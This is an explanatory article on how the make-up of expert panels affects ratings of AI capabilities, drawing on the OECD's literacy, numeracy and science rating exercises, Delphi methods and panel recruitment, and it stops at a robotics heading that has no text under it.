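# Composing expert panels to rate AI capabilities across subfields such as robotics and language

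## Why the make-up of an expert panel matters

In artificial intelligence (AI) assessment, an expert panel is a group of people chosen for their knowledge to rate what AI systems can do. Governments and researchers use panels when they want to know how close AI has come to the abilities that people use at work or learn at school. AI research has many subfields, such as language processing, computer vision and robotics, each with its own methods, tests and conferences. Nobody follows all of them closely, so a panel of language researchers may answer the same question differently from a panel of roboticists.

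Whether AI can give a manicure is a question of this kind. Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman took the task from American exam materials and included it in a set of work tasks for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The candidate performs a complete manicure with a hand massage, wipes surplus cream off the nails and polishes them. A rater needs to know both that the massage is part of the job and what machines exist. According to Premium Beauty News' *10Beauty raises USD 23.5 million to expand robotic manicures*, an American company has built a machine that uses computer vision and precision robotics for polish removal, nail shaping, cuticle care, colour, top coat and drying. This list does not include a massage. De la Torre's *El robot que retira el esmalte, lima y pinta las uñas* (August 2026) reported that the machine does almost the whole manicure without human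 help and that the company was preparing to bring it to 850 salons. Both articles cover a funding round, so they are weaker evidence than a trial with measured results. A roboticist who has read about the machine might overlook the massage and say yes, while a cosmetologist who has never heard of it might say no and be wrong about most of the other steps.

Judging an office e-mail calls for different knowledge. In a German exam task that Staneva and colleagues also used, the candidate writes an e-mail to a line manager that explains an analysis of customer complaints and proposes solutions. Any rater can give that task to a chatbot and read the result a minute later, but judging whether the tone suits the manager and whether the solutions would work takes office experience.

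Errors in such ratings can carry over into policy. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* describes a measure that compares current AI capabilities with the requirements of occupations across nine cognitive, social and physical domains. When the OECD (2026) applied it, language and reasoning systems were most relevant to some occupations, while robotics, machine vision and embodied AI were more relevant to others. A panel that knows language models well but knows little about robots would therefore be more likely to misjudge the prospects of welders than those of clerks.

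### Why organisers ask experts when benchmarks exist

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers directly test and score AI systems. Benchmark tests are easier to repeat than expert meetings and rely less on opinion, so the case for a panel depends on what benchmarks leave out. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe the methods of the OECD's work on AI and skills, note that benchmarks often measure performance on specific, narrow tasks, and that nobody had combined them into broad capability areas that a ministry could use. They add that benchmarks miss some skills that matter for people, and that many offer no comparison with human performance.

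Evidence about AI capabilities was still scattered in early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of general-purpose AI, found no single, continuously updated synthesis of these capabilities and described policymakers as working from a patchwork of benchmarks and other sources. It also pointed to data contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that a score from a narrow, sandboxed task may overstate or understate what a system can do in real use.

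Two counts from 2026 found that AI benchmarks neglect several kinds of work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks, to the occupations of the US labour market. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American employment. Management work is 88% digital by their estimate, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples concern it. The benchmarks also give little attention to personal care and largely omit interpersonal skills. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, since developers favour tasks that they can state in a few lines and check automatically. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, sorted 452 public benchmarks into a standard list of 41 work activities and found none for the physical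 and managerial ones. Neither count covers robotics testing properly, because Hudson's catalogue comes from a site that tracks language models, and Wang and colleagues set out to study digital agents. Still, the counts establish that a ministry relying on the best-known AI scores would have almost nothing on manual work.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* uses expert judgement for capabilities that lack formal assessments, such as social interaction and creativity. Language and vision, by contrast, have decades of benchmarks. The OECD also asks experts whether existing tests measure the capabilities they are named for.

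*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, anchoring (the pull of a number that a person has just seen) and selection bias among the limits of expert surveys. Of these, selection bias is the one that concerns the make-up of a panel. According to Baret and colleagues, raters also tend to reason from the benchmark results they know, and no one can keep up with the thousands that exist. Which results a rater knows depends a good deal on the subfield they read and publish in.

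### Knowledge of AI and knowledge of the task

Rating a work task requires two kinds of knowledge that few people combine. An AI researcher knows what current techniques can do. Outsiders find this hard to learn because, as Baret and colleagues observe, the knowledge exists only in highly technical language, is scattered across the literature and changes fast. A task specialist, such as a nurse or a metalworker, knows what the work demands, including which steps a novice gets wrong, what counts as an acceptable result and what varies from one customer to the next.

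Without a task specialist, researchers have to guess at what a task demands. Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* that some AI experts, even those with robotics expertise, did not know metalwork or cosmetology well enough to match the demands of a task to existing robots. Some searched the internet for explanations of the work. The description of a chemical waving task did not mention hair type, which affects how long the product must stay on. People who write occupational exams deal with this problem by consulting what Staneva and colleagues call subject matter experts, who work in the profession and can say which activities are important and frequent.

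A task specialist's description may still be of limited use to a roboticist. Job analysis for human workers uses attributes such as dexterity and strength, and human readers fill in the rest from experience. To judge a robot, an expert wants to know the object's weight, size and fragility, and whether it will always be in the same place. Someone has to translate the description into these terms, and a panel with both task specialists and roboticists can do so during the rating.

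AI researchers' knowledge also varies by subfield. As a possible explanation for disagreement among raters, Baret and colleagues suggest that experts in language processing might not know all the recent advances in computer vision and might therefore rate AI too low on questions with pictures. *Inspect Robots* (2026) notes that multimodal language models, which process images as well as text, are increasingly able to carry out physical tasks without training for the specific task. A roboticist who does not follow language models could just as plausibly miss an advance in robotics that began in language-model research.

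Unfamiliarity can push ratings up as well as down. A rater who has not heard of a working system will tend to guess too low, but one who has seen only a successful demonstration may guess too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example from the start of the year: leading robot models could follow an instruction to clean a kitchen, carrying out a sequence of steps in an unfamiliar but controlled room, but they coped poorly with unusual object shapes and unexpected events. A rater who had seen only a video of the cleaning could miss the trouble with unusual shapes, which one learns about from the technical paper or from working with the robot.

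Organisers cannot always solve the problem by sending each question to experts in one subfield. Baret and colleagues considered dividing test questions this way but found that many involve more than one subfield. For example, a question with a diagram and a paragraph of text needs both vision and language.

### Judging language and judging embodied capability

Language capability is the ability to understand, produce and reason with text or speech. Embodied capability is a robot's ability to sense its surroundings, move and handle objects. Raters can check their beliefs about one of these capabilities more easily than about the other.

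Language capabilities are easy to check. A rater who doubts that a model can summarise a contract can try it, change the wording and try again. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that another laboratory can also repeat question-answering tests, because they use fixed inputs and often have a deterministic scoring rule. But easy access does not make every user a good judge. Results depend on the prompt and the choice of examples, so it is hard to establish that a system cannot do something, and a few failures on a free chatbot are weak evidence about the strongest model.

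Raters usually have no robot to try. Kalamova's experts said that robots capable of complex manipulation exist but are not widely accessible, and that good ones are difficult to obtain even for experiments. Most raters must therefore rely on published trials, which provide little evidence. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) calls real-world evaluation the gold standard but describes it as slow, hard to reproduce and generally confined to small laboratory studies, with very few public hardware evaluations. The same robot program can do well in one laboratory and badly in the next because the hardware, calibration or scene layout differs, or because a person stepped in to help. *Physical AI* (2026) also notes the labour of scoring by hand and resetting the scene after each attempt. Some organisers have reduced the differences between laboratories by sharing equipment. In the Real Robot Challenge,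 entrants submitted code that ran on eight identical robots at one institute.

Testing robots in simulation is cheaper than testing them on hardware, but a rater has to know how to discount the results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) discusses a benchmark in which coding agents control simulated robots. The agents succeeded 45% of the time when they could look up the exact state of every object, and 68% of the time when they could also return the simulator to a saved state and retry a hard stage. A physical robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake this way. Someone outside robotics who read only the 68% figure could easily mistake it for a forecast of how the agents would perform on hardware.

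Any answer also depends on the robot's surroundings and on safety. Kalamova's experts distinguished factories, where engineers can arrange the environment to suit the robot, from homes and personal services, where they mostly cannot. Soft materials such as hair are difficult to handle, and contact with a human body makes mistakes more serious. Safety also limits what researchers can test. For the robot trials in *HazardArena* (2026), a supervisor stood by with an emergency stop, a soft mannequin took the place of a baby, and the experimenters disconnected the power strip from the mains. These sensible precautions also make the trials differ from the situations they represent.

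A yes-or-no rating of whether AI can do a physical task depends on unstated assumptions about the robot, the room and the acceptable risk. If each rater makes these assumptions separately, two raters with the same view of the technology can give different ratings.

### How a panel arrives at one answer

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements, usually when direct evidence is scarce or missing. Its methods differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other.

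Mathematical aggregation means averaging separate ratings. In its pure form the raters never meet. It copes well with large panels and long lists of questions, nobody can dominate, and the calculation is open to inspection. Its main weakness is that equal weights treat the person who knows the relevant system like the person who has never heard of it. (Organisers can also give unequal weights, for instance according to results on test questions.) With equal weights, the effect of panel make-up is simple arithmetic. If a share *s* of the panel are roboticists with a mean rating *R*, and the other raters have a mean of *O*, the panel's mean is

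*sR* + (1 − *s*)*O*.

Suppose roboticists are 70% confident that AI can do a task and everyone else is 30% confident. A panel of ten would average 38% with two roboticists and 62% with eight, even though no one has changed their mind. The median, or middle rating, would go from 30% to 70%. A median protects the result from one eccentric rater, but it also discounts a minority who may be the only ones to know the decisive fact. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns in its guidance on expert elicitation that the fraction of experts who hold a view is not proportional to the probability that the view is correct.

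Behavioural aggregation means reaching a group judgement through discussion. It suits small, mixed panels and complicated questions, because members can settle what the task involves before they rate it. Its main strength is that members can defer to those who know more. For example, a language researcher who learns of a working robot during the meeting can take it into account. But discussion can also make groups more extreme or overconfident, or lead members to simply agree with a forceful speaker, who may not come from the right subfield. Much depends on the facilitator, who has to draw out every member without offering an opinion.

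The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation devised in the 1950s, is meant to let experts share knowledge without the social pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, usually giving reasons. A facilitator summarises the answers and sends them back, and the experts revise their ratings. This repeats until the panel agrees sufficiently or the organisers stop. The result is a statistical summary of the last ratings. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of a forecasting textbook, puts the usual panel at 5 to 20 experts, though much larger ones exist. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 participants, who rated risks in three monthly rounds. Between rounds, they saw histograms of the group's answers alongside the unsigned reasons.

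The method's main strength is that experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers, but it depends heavily on the summary they are shown, which is its main weakness. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) observes that facilitators' framing affects how the panel sees its own views, and that conditions attached to a judgement tend to get lost. For example, "Yes, if the nails are short and the customer keeps still" can become a score of 75 with no conditions attached.

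Ipsos, a research company that ran a Delphi study on AI and skills published by the UK government, says a principle of the method is that ideas from all contributors have equal value. This is reasonable for a forecast, since nobody yet knows the outcome. But what AI can do today is, as Baret and colleagues put it, something that should be knowable, and on a given task one or two members may know it while the others do not. That is an argument for letting experts talk between rounds. In the protocol in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts first make private estimates with written reasons, then discuss the points on which they differ, and then estimate again, with no obligation to agree or to change their first answer.

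## The OECD panels on reading and mathematics, 2016 to 2022

The OECD's first panel on AI rated its ability to read, do arithmetic and carry out simple computer tasks. In 2016, 11 computer scientists met for two days at the Russell Sage Foundation, an American research funder, to go through the questions of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC). The survey tests people aged 16 to 65 on everyday problems such as finding a fact in a job posting or managing a budget. It has 57 questions on literacy and 56 on numeracy. The 2016 pilot also covered problem solving with computers, which the later panels left out. In *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, Elliott (2017) presented the exercise as a first step towards assessing computers on all the skills that people use at work.

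Using a test written for people lets a ministry compare the experts' ratings of AI with the scores of adults in 39 countries and economies. The experts were computer scientists recommended by other computer scientists and by social scientists who study AI and the economy. The experts' fields included language processing, reasoning, common sense, computer vision and machine learning.

### The rating rule

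The experts answered Yes, No or Maybe to whether AI could solve each question. Nobody had built a system for this test, so they had to imagine one, and at the meeting they agreed on limits for it. The system could use only techniques already described in the literature, and a development team would have one year and USD 1 million to adapt them to the test.

One of the numeracy questions shows a logbook in which a saleswoman records the miles she drives on work trips. The test-taker works out her expenses for the last trip by multiplying the miles by a rate per mile and adding a fixed daily amount. The arithmetic is trivial for a computer, but a system also has to read the logbook, find the right trip and identify which formula applies.

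Another question requires counting the bottles in a picture of packaged bottles. Most adults find it easy, but the experts gave AI their lowest rating on it because the packaging made many of the bottles unrecognisable to a machine. Rating AI on the mathematics test therefore took some knowledge of computer vision.

The pilot had two weaknesses that the OECD later tried to correct. Some experts answered "Maybe" when they did not know, while others used it to mean a hesitant "Yes". Experts also had little time to share knowledge, so one who knew of a relevant technique could do little more than mention a research article before the group moved on.

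### The modified Delphi method in practice

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) describes the follow-up, which began in December 2021, again with 11 experts. Six had taken part in 2016, and the first group had recommended most of the five newcomers. Most of the panel worked on language or reasoning. Two listed vision among their fields, and one of them also listed robotics.

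This time the OECD used a modified Delphi method. The experts received the test questions a week in advance, then had two weeks to rate them in an online survey. They rated their confidence that AI could carry out each task from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it") in steps of 25, or chose "Don't know", rather than answering Yes, No or Maybe. They could explain each rating in writing and e-mail questions to the whole group. Ten days after the survey they met online for four hours. Each had a handout showing their own rating of every question next to the group average, and they spent most of the discussion on the questions they disagreed on.

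The experts could change their survey ratings after the meeting, but none did. Baret and colleagues suggest that the experts had already explained at the meeting how they would change their judgements, and that they did not want to spend more time on the survey after going through its 113 questions once. The OECD dropped the option from its later studies.

The percentages therefore record what the experts thought before the discussion. If a language researcher learned something about vision in those four hours, the OECD could report it in its account of the meeting, but it had no effect on the ratings. In this respect, they are much closer to a plain average of separate opinions than the method's name suggests.

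### Reading

To get one figure for the whole test, the OECD counted ratings of 0% and 25% as No and ratings of 75% and 100% as Yes. It left out the Maybes and treated a question as solvable if more than half of the remaining experts said Yes. By this rule, the 2016 panel expected AI to solve 55% of the literacy questions and the 2021 panel expected 80%. Elliott had averaged the ratings, so the OECD recalculated the 2016 figure. The expected share rose most for the hardest questions, at Levels 4 and 5, from 20% to 70%.

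The rise fits the quick improvement in language benchmark scores after researchers introduced large pre-trained language models, such as GPT and BERT, in 2018. These models learn from huge amounts of text before developers adapt them to a particular task.

Five of the 11 raters had changed between the two panels, so the increase could have come from more optimistic newcomers. The OECD checked this by looking only at the six experts who took part both times, and found a larger rise, from 48% to 85%. Five of the six gave higher ratings the second time. The sixth, Vasile Rus, gave lower ones, and explained that in 2021 he had imagined a more general system that handled reading tasks as flexibly as a person. The statistical support is modest, as expected with so few raters. The OECD calls the difference between the two full panels significant at *p* = 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of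 0.05.

The experts were fairly comfortable rating the literacy questions, which resembled commercial applications and benchmarks they knew, such as one that involves answering questions about a passage of text. On average, 78% of the experts who gave a definite answer to a question agreed with the majority. But the most sceptical expert thought AI could solve 46% of the questions, while the most optimistic thought it could solve all of them.

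### Mathematics

In numeracy, the expected success rate for AI fell from about 80% in 2016 to 66% in the follow-up. The experts' discussion suggested that AI's numeracy had probably changed little, and they did not believe it had got worse. The OECD also calls the decline implausible.

Whether AI appeared to improve or decline depended on whose ratings the OECD counted. Among the six returning experts, the majority verdict rose at every level of difficulty, going from 54% to 93% for Level 3 questions. Individual ratings within this group moved in different directions. The average rating from Ken Forbus, who works on reasoning, rose from 51% to 98%, while Rus's fell from 70% to 2%.

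Majority voting made the problem worse. Of the 15 people who rated numeracy, including four specialists who joined in 2022, about five said No to nearly everything and about five said Yes to nearly everything. These two groups cancelled each other out, so the other five decided most questions, often by a single vote. Averaging the ratings would have avoided the sudden jumps from No to Yes, but if half a panel says 0% and the other half says 100%, the average of 50% looks like a moderate opinion that nobody holds.

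The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) measures disagreement among the experts by averaging each expert's ratings across all questions in a test and taking the standard deviation of these averages. For numeracy, it was 22.3 in 2016, 35.1 in 2021 and 24.0 among the specialists in 2022. For literacy, and for a separate study on school science questions, it was between 14.5 and 17.3. A standard deviation of 35.1 means roughly that an expert's average rating tended to lie 35 percentage points above or below the panel's mean. The highest possible value is about 50, when half the experts answer 0% to every question and the other half answer 100%.

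This measure detects experts who are stricter or more generous across the whole test, but it misses disagreements on individual questions that cancel out when each expert's ratings are averaged. If two experts each say Yes to opposite halves of the questions, they disagree on every question but have the same average.

The 2021 experts were also more certain of their answers. About half of the numeracy questions received three or more answers of Maybe or "Don't know" in 2016, compared with 18% in the follow-up. The OECD suggests that experts agreed more easily in 2016, when there was little research on the subject to disagree about.

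The uncertainty about numeracy affected the conclusions for employment. According to the OECD, 27% of workers use numeracy every day and have skills at or below Level 2 of the test. Including those at Level 3 raises the figure to 44%. The panel's ratings put AI somewhere between these levels, so the estimated share of workers AI could affect ranged from 27% to 44%.

### A narrow system or a general one

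The logbook question shows how the experts came to disagree. One group rated it high because they thought developers could train an existing question-answering system further on many similar tables. The other group accepted that this might work for the logbook alone, but they had in mind a single system that could also handle the maps, graphs and pictures in the rest of the test. They rated the question low because they doubted that anyone could build such a system within the limits.

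The instructions asked the experts to rate a single system for all numeracy questions, but not everyone rated on that basis. The experts' designs for such a system differed along with their ratings. One optimistic expert proposed training a separate program on each type of question and using another program to send each question to the right one. This design would fit the test but might fail if the questions changed slightly. An expert with middling ratings preferred to combine components for language, images and problem solving. Some experts who gave low ratings had in mind a single model trained on many tasks and formats at once, a technique then still under development.

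When the two camps discussed this, they found that they agreed on much of the substance. Both thought that a collection of narrow solutions could pass the test, and that general mathematical ability was still beyond AI.

### Four specialists in mathematical reasoning

In September 2022, the OECD had four AI specialists in mathematical reasoning rate the numeracy questions again. It chose them for their publications or their participation in relevant conferences. They received better instructions, which described the skills behind the test, gave nine example questions and asked each specialist to outline one system for the whole test before rating. The specialists could assume a budget on the scale of a major commercial AI project, because the first panel had found USD 1 million unrealistic. They could also ignore trivial obstacles, such as a system's difficulty with clicking on an answer.

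The specialists found the exercise easier than the first panel had. Most of the original 11 had considered the numeracy questions far from the problems AI researchers usually studied. Work on mathematics had concentrated on proving theorems and on word problems, and companies had shown little interest in everyday tasks that mix text with tables and pictures. The specialists knew the relevant research, considered the instructions clear, and did not see the variety of question types as an obstacle to rating a single system.

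Their ratings still diverged, with one specialist very negative, one mostly positive and two in between. This time they disagreed about timing. Since the first round, developers had released language models adapted to quantitative problems, such as Google's Minerva, and leading laboratories were working on models that could process images as well as text. Three specialists reasoned that, at this pace, a development team would have a working system in less than a year. The fourth rated the existing techniques, which could not yet solve the test, but agreed that AI would probably solve it within a year.

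The original rule allowed both readings. Giving a team a year to adapt current techniques makes sense if those techniques stay roughly the same during that year. But this field was changing so fast that raters had to decide whether the team could also use what other researchers published in the meantime. The OECD concluded that future instructions should set a shorter period.

### Missing knowledge or an unclear question

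The split over numeracy has two main explanations. The experts may have known too little about the parts of AI outside their own subfields, or they may have understood the question differently.

Some of the evidence suggests that the experts disagreed because they lacked knowledge. The panel agreed more on literacy, where everyone knew the main techniques, than on numeracy, where few did. The specialists' ratings also varied less than the first panel's, with a standard deviation of 24.0 against 35.1. But the specialists also had better instructions, and a standard deviation based on four people is unreliable. To separate the effects of knowledge and instructions, the OECD would have needed to give the new instructions to the original panel, or the old ones to some of the specialists. Some of the original experts discussed the new materials at a workshop but did not rate the test again.

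Experts from the same subfield often gave different ratings, which would be unexpected if subfield knowledge were the main cause of the disagreement. Rus and Jerry Hobbs both work on language processing, but their average ratings for numeracy in 2021 were 2% and 95%. Of the two experts who listed vision among their fields, Chandra Bhagavatula was near the bottom of the panel and Anthony Cohn was near the top. The lowest ratings among the specialists came from Dan Hendrycks. He was first author of the paper on MATH, a leading benchmark for mathematical reasoning, so unfamiliarity with recent research is unlikely to explain his low ratings.

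The specialists also made little difference to the overall result. Their rating was slightly higher than that of the original 11 experts at most levels of difficulty, but 12 points lower at Level 2. The OECD takes this to mean that neither the new expertise nor the new instructions had much effect on the group rating. That is reasonable, though the two changes could also have offset each other.

The evidence that the question was unclear comes mainly from the experts' own accounts. Rus said that his ratings had fallen because he imagined a different system. The two camps of 2021 and the four specialists all gave reasons that concerned the task more than the technology. But the literacy panel had faced the same ambiguity. Some of its members thought that matching words in the question to words in the text would be enough, while others expected a system to interpret what it read. Their ratings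 differed as a result, but far less than in numeracy. This is probably because language models could already handle many kinds of text, so whether a rater had a narrow or a general system in mind mattered much less than it did for the numeracy test, which mixed formats.

On balance, the experts split on numeracy more because the question was unclear than because they lacked knowledge. Specialist knowledge made the rating easier but did not make the raters agree. Because nobody revised their ratings, the OECD could not check whether agreement in the discussion would have led to similar ratings. Nearly everyone on these panels worked on language or reasoning, so the results are only weak evidence about panels that combine very different subfields.

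### Ratings compared with AI systems

The OECD later compared some expert ratings with an AI system's answers, using questions from its PISA test for 15-year-olds instead of the adult test. Experts had rated 16 of the science questions in 2022, and researchers then gave the same questions to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. According to the OECD, GPT-3.5 solved 12. The experts had given high ratings to 11 of these 12 and an average of 47% to the other. They had rated two of the four questions that GPT-3.5 failed as more likely solvable than not, at 55% and 62%.

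If an average above 50% counts as a Yes, the experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions. The OECD sees this as evidence that experts can judge current AI correctly. But someone who said Yes to everything would have been right about 12, so the comparison shows little about how well the experts could tell hard questions from easy ones. GPT-3.5 came out in March 2022, before the experts gave their ratings, so the comparison tests their knowledge of existing systems rather than their foresight. Because the science questions are mostly text, the result is more relevant to the literacy ratings than to the disputed numeracy ratings.

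Three members of the 2016 panel also forecast that AI would solve 40% of the hardest numeracy questions by 2026. Their forecast was lower than the full panel's rating of AI in 2016 because the three were its most sceptical members on numeracy. In the follow-up, most of the 11 experts expected AI to solve every literacy and numeracy question by 2026, and the four specialists expected the same for numeracy.

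Systems improved quickly after the last ratings. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, six months after the specialists' assessment, and it did better than GPT-3.5 on most of the academic exams that researchers tried. It performed well in undergraduate mathematics but often failed at graduate level. This fits the specialists' view that AI was close to solving the numeracy test, although success in undergraduate mathematics does not show that a model could count the packaged bottles.

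## The OECD experiment in recruiting a larger panel

In June 2022, the OECD asked a larger group of AI researchers to rate AI on school science questions. Its panels on reading and mathematics had never had more than 11 members at a time. The OECD wanted to know how much time and money a larger panel would take, and whether its ratings would differ from a small panel's. For comparison, 12 core experts, members of the small group of researchers who worked with the OECD project over several years, rated the same questions.

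The 20 questions came from the OECD's PISA test for 15-year-olds and were already public. Easy questions (Levels 1 and 2) ask students to recall simple facts or apply common scientific knowledge. Medium ones (Levels 3 and 4) ask them to explain or predict something, or to pick out the relevant information from competing claims. Hard ones (Levels 5 and 6) require conceptual models or an understanding of how scientists designed a study. Most questions are text only, but some include images, graphics or tables.

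### Finding the candidates

The OECD first asked the core experts to recommend others, a method called snowballing. Its staff then added names from the web pages of research laboratories, conference attendee lists, and public and private organisations. Baret and colleagues explain that the list had to cover all the relevant fields, such as language processing, computer vision and reasoning, and that the OECD also wanted variety in gender and country. The final list had 170 experienced researchers, 111 men and 59 women, from 19 countries. The OECD recruited graduate students separately, through the core experts and a form it sent to university forums.

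The OECD approached the experienced researchers in two steps, because people are more likely to agree to a large request after they have agreed to a small one. The first e-mail briefly presented the project and asked whether they were interested. If a core expert had recommended the researcher, the e-mail named that expert and offered an online call. Only researchers who said they were interested received details of the survey and the reward.

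| Group | Contacted | Replied | Completed the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by core experts | 119 | 34 | 13 |
| Found by OECD staff | 51 | 10 | 5 |
| Graduate students | Unknown | 19 | 15 |
| Total | At least 189 | 63 | 33 |

The total of 189 includes only the students who replied, since nobody knows how many saw the form. The completion rate of 17% (33 of 189) is therefore too high. Among the experienced researchers, 18 of 170 completed the survey, or 11%. Most of those who dropped out after replying told the OECD that they lacked time or interest, although 15 of them still wanted to meet the project team.

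### Money and co-authorship

The OECD offered each student EUR 250. It randomly divided the 44 experienced researchers who had replied into four groups of 11. It offered one group EUR 800, another co-authorship of a future report, a third both, and the fourth neither. More than half of the group offered only money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of the group offered only co-authorship. The group offered both had the highest completion rate, and the group offered neither had a low one. Baret and colleagues conclude that money matters most.

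Groups of 11 are too small to rank the four offers precisely. A difference of six completions to two, for example, would not be statistically significant (*p* = 0.18 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). The effect of money is clearer when the groups are combined. The OECD's description implies that at least 13 of the 22 researchers who expected money completed the survey, compared with at most 5 of the 22 who did not. If money made no difference, a gap this large would arise only about 3% of the time. The experiment can't show whether offering co-authorship as well as payment has any further effect.

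The participants gave a different account of their motives. Of the four possible reasons for taking part listed in the survey, interest in the assessment and its questions was the strongest and co-authorship the weakest. But only people who finished the survey answered this question, so the results exclude anyone who lost interest earlier.

For ethical reasons, the OECD gave everyone who finished the survey both EUR 800 and co-authorship, regardless of what it had first offered them. Paying the 18 experienced researchers alone cost EUR 14,400, in addition to the staff time spent finding them. The OECD would have to repeat such a survey every two to five years to keep its measures up to date.

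Baret and colleagues considered easier methods. An open call on the internet would bring in more people, but would not ensure they had the necessary expertise. Giving each rater only some of the questions would shorten the survey, but reliably estimating the missing answers takes a large panel, which the OECD had trouble recruiting.

### Who joined the panel

The core experts' recommendations helped recruitment less than Baret and colleagues suggest. They point out that 77% of the experienced researchers who replied had been recommended, but so had 70% of those the OECD contacted. The reply rate was 29% for recommended researchers and 20% for those staff had found, but the difference was not statistically significant. Completion rates were closer, at 11% for recommended researchers and 10% for the others.

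Recommendations quickly produce a list of people whose expertise someone can vouch for, but researchers tend to suggest people they know, who often work in the same subfield and read the same papers. The core group, mostly language and reasoning researchers, had itself grown largely through recommendations. Someone with an unusual approach, or from a country where the core experts have few contacts, is less likely to be recommended. The OECD could correct for this when it drew up the list, but it could not control who replied.

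The list of authors gives some idea of who took part. The OECD chapter on the study has 37 authors from outside the organisation, which matches the 33 new participants plus the four specialists in mathematical reasoning. Twelve of the 37 were at the Universitat Politècnica de València, and 29 were at institutions in Spain or the United States, so the panel was much less international than the recruitment list, which covered 19 countries. José Hernández-Orallo, who wrote another chapter of the same report with Anthony Cohn, also works in Valencia, so personal contacts probably explain part of the concentration there.

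Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, criticise a similar habit in research that compares AI with people. The human sample is often whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students and collaborators, who are not typical of humanity. Expert panellists don't need to be typical, but they do need to know different things, and people from one network may all lack the same knowledge.

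Researchers in industry were also hard to recruit because, according to Baret and colleagues, they often feel uncomfortable taking part in such a survey when they have to protect business secrets. The payment may also have been too small to attract them. Only two of the 37 outside authors listed a company as their affiliation. People who build commercial systems often know better than academics how far a published technique will go with more money and data, and they know about failures that nobody published. This knowledge is useful even though the survey asked only about techniques already described in the literature, which academics could in principle assess on their own.

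### Twelve experts compared with 33

Both panels were more confident that AI could solve easy questions than hard ones, but the larger panel gave lower ratings at every difficulty level. The table shows the average confidence ratings.

| Difficulty | 12 core experts | 33 new participants | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (Levels 1 and 2) | 78% | 73% | 5 |
| Medium (Levels 3 and 4) | 62% | 53% | 9 |
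| Hard (Levels 5 and 6) | 56% | 45% | 11 |

The OECD considered these results similar and concluded that more experts do not add value. It decided to rely on small groups of familiar experts in future.

Chance could explain the gap. In the reading and science studies, the experts' average ratings had a standard deviation *s* of roughly 16 points. For two panels with *n*₁ and *n*₂ members, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

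*s* √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

With 12 and 33 members, this is about 5.4 points. The average gap of about 8 points is one and a half times as large, which is not unusual for two panels that really agree. But the observed gap is also compatible with a true gap of almost 19 points, so the study was too small to establish that the panels agreed.

A similar calculation supports the OECD's decision to stay with small panels. The standard error of one panel's average is *s*/√*n*, so going from 12 members to 33 lowers it from 4.6 points to 2.8, a modest gain for so much recruiting. However, averaging reduces only the errors that differ between raters. If everyone in a network underrates AI by 10 points on questions with pictures, their average on those questions will be 10 points too low however many take part. The core experts recommended 13 of the 18 experienced newcomers, so the two panels may well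 have shared such errors. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independently recruited panels.

The panels differed in more than size. The core experts had taken part in the OECD's earlier rating exercises and received the science questions in advance. The newcomers had a month to complete the survey but no advance materials and no contact with each other. They could also choose any number from 0% to 100%, rather than one of a few fixed steps.

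Nearly half of the newcomers were students, and the OECD did not publish separate results for them. If the 18 experienced newcomers had given the same ratings as the core experts, the students would have had to average 32% on the hard questions to bring the whole group down to 45%. They would have had to average 67% on the easy ones. Students may have been that much more pessimistic about the hard questions, but it seems more likely that at least some experienced newcomers also gave lower ratings than the core experts.

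The OECD also treats the comparison as a test of discussion in a small group against averaging across a large one. The core experts held an online discussion after the survey, but as in the reading and mathematics study, none of them revised their ratings afterwards. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether discussion improves ratings.

### The check against GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5's answers provide evidence on whether the ratings were correct. The model solved 12 of the 16 questions that researchers gave it, and the experts had rated two of the four it failed as likely successes. It solved every question at Levels 1 and 2 and failed only on medium or hard ones. Questions that are harder for students were evidently harder for the model too, which a rater could have predicted without knowing much about AI.

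The OECD compared GPT-3.5 with one average rating per question, not with each panel separately, but the result still gives some indication of which panel was closer. A well-calibrated panel's average confidence equals the share of questions that AI can solve. GPT-3.5 solved 75% of the 16 questions. The larger panel's average was at most 73%, its figure for the easiest questions, and probably well below that. On those easiest questions, the core experts' 78% was also closer to the model's score of 100%. Sixteen questions are too few to be sure, but nothing in the comparison suggests that the larger panel's lower ratings were more accurate.

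A broader comparison supports the same conclusion. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, GPT-3.5 solved 66% of the PISA science questions in its tests, and GPT-4 solved 84%. GPT-4's score is not a fair test of the experts' ratings, because they had to judge the techniques of 2022 and GPT-4 came out nine months after the survey.

It is unclear how much the experts could have known about GPT-3.5, because the OECD's publications give different release dates for it. The chapter on the study gives March 2022, three months before the survey. Schleicher's *ChatGPT and PISA* also dates a science score of 65% to that month. But *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* gives November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If the researchers tested a version from November, the experts had been judging from its predecessors, and their ratings on the 16 questions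 deserve slightly more credit.

### Why the result may not apply to robotics

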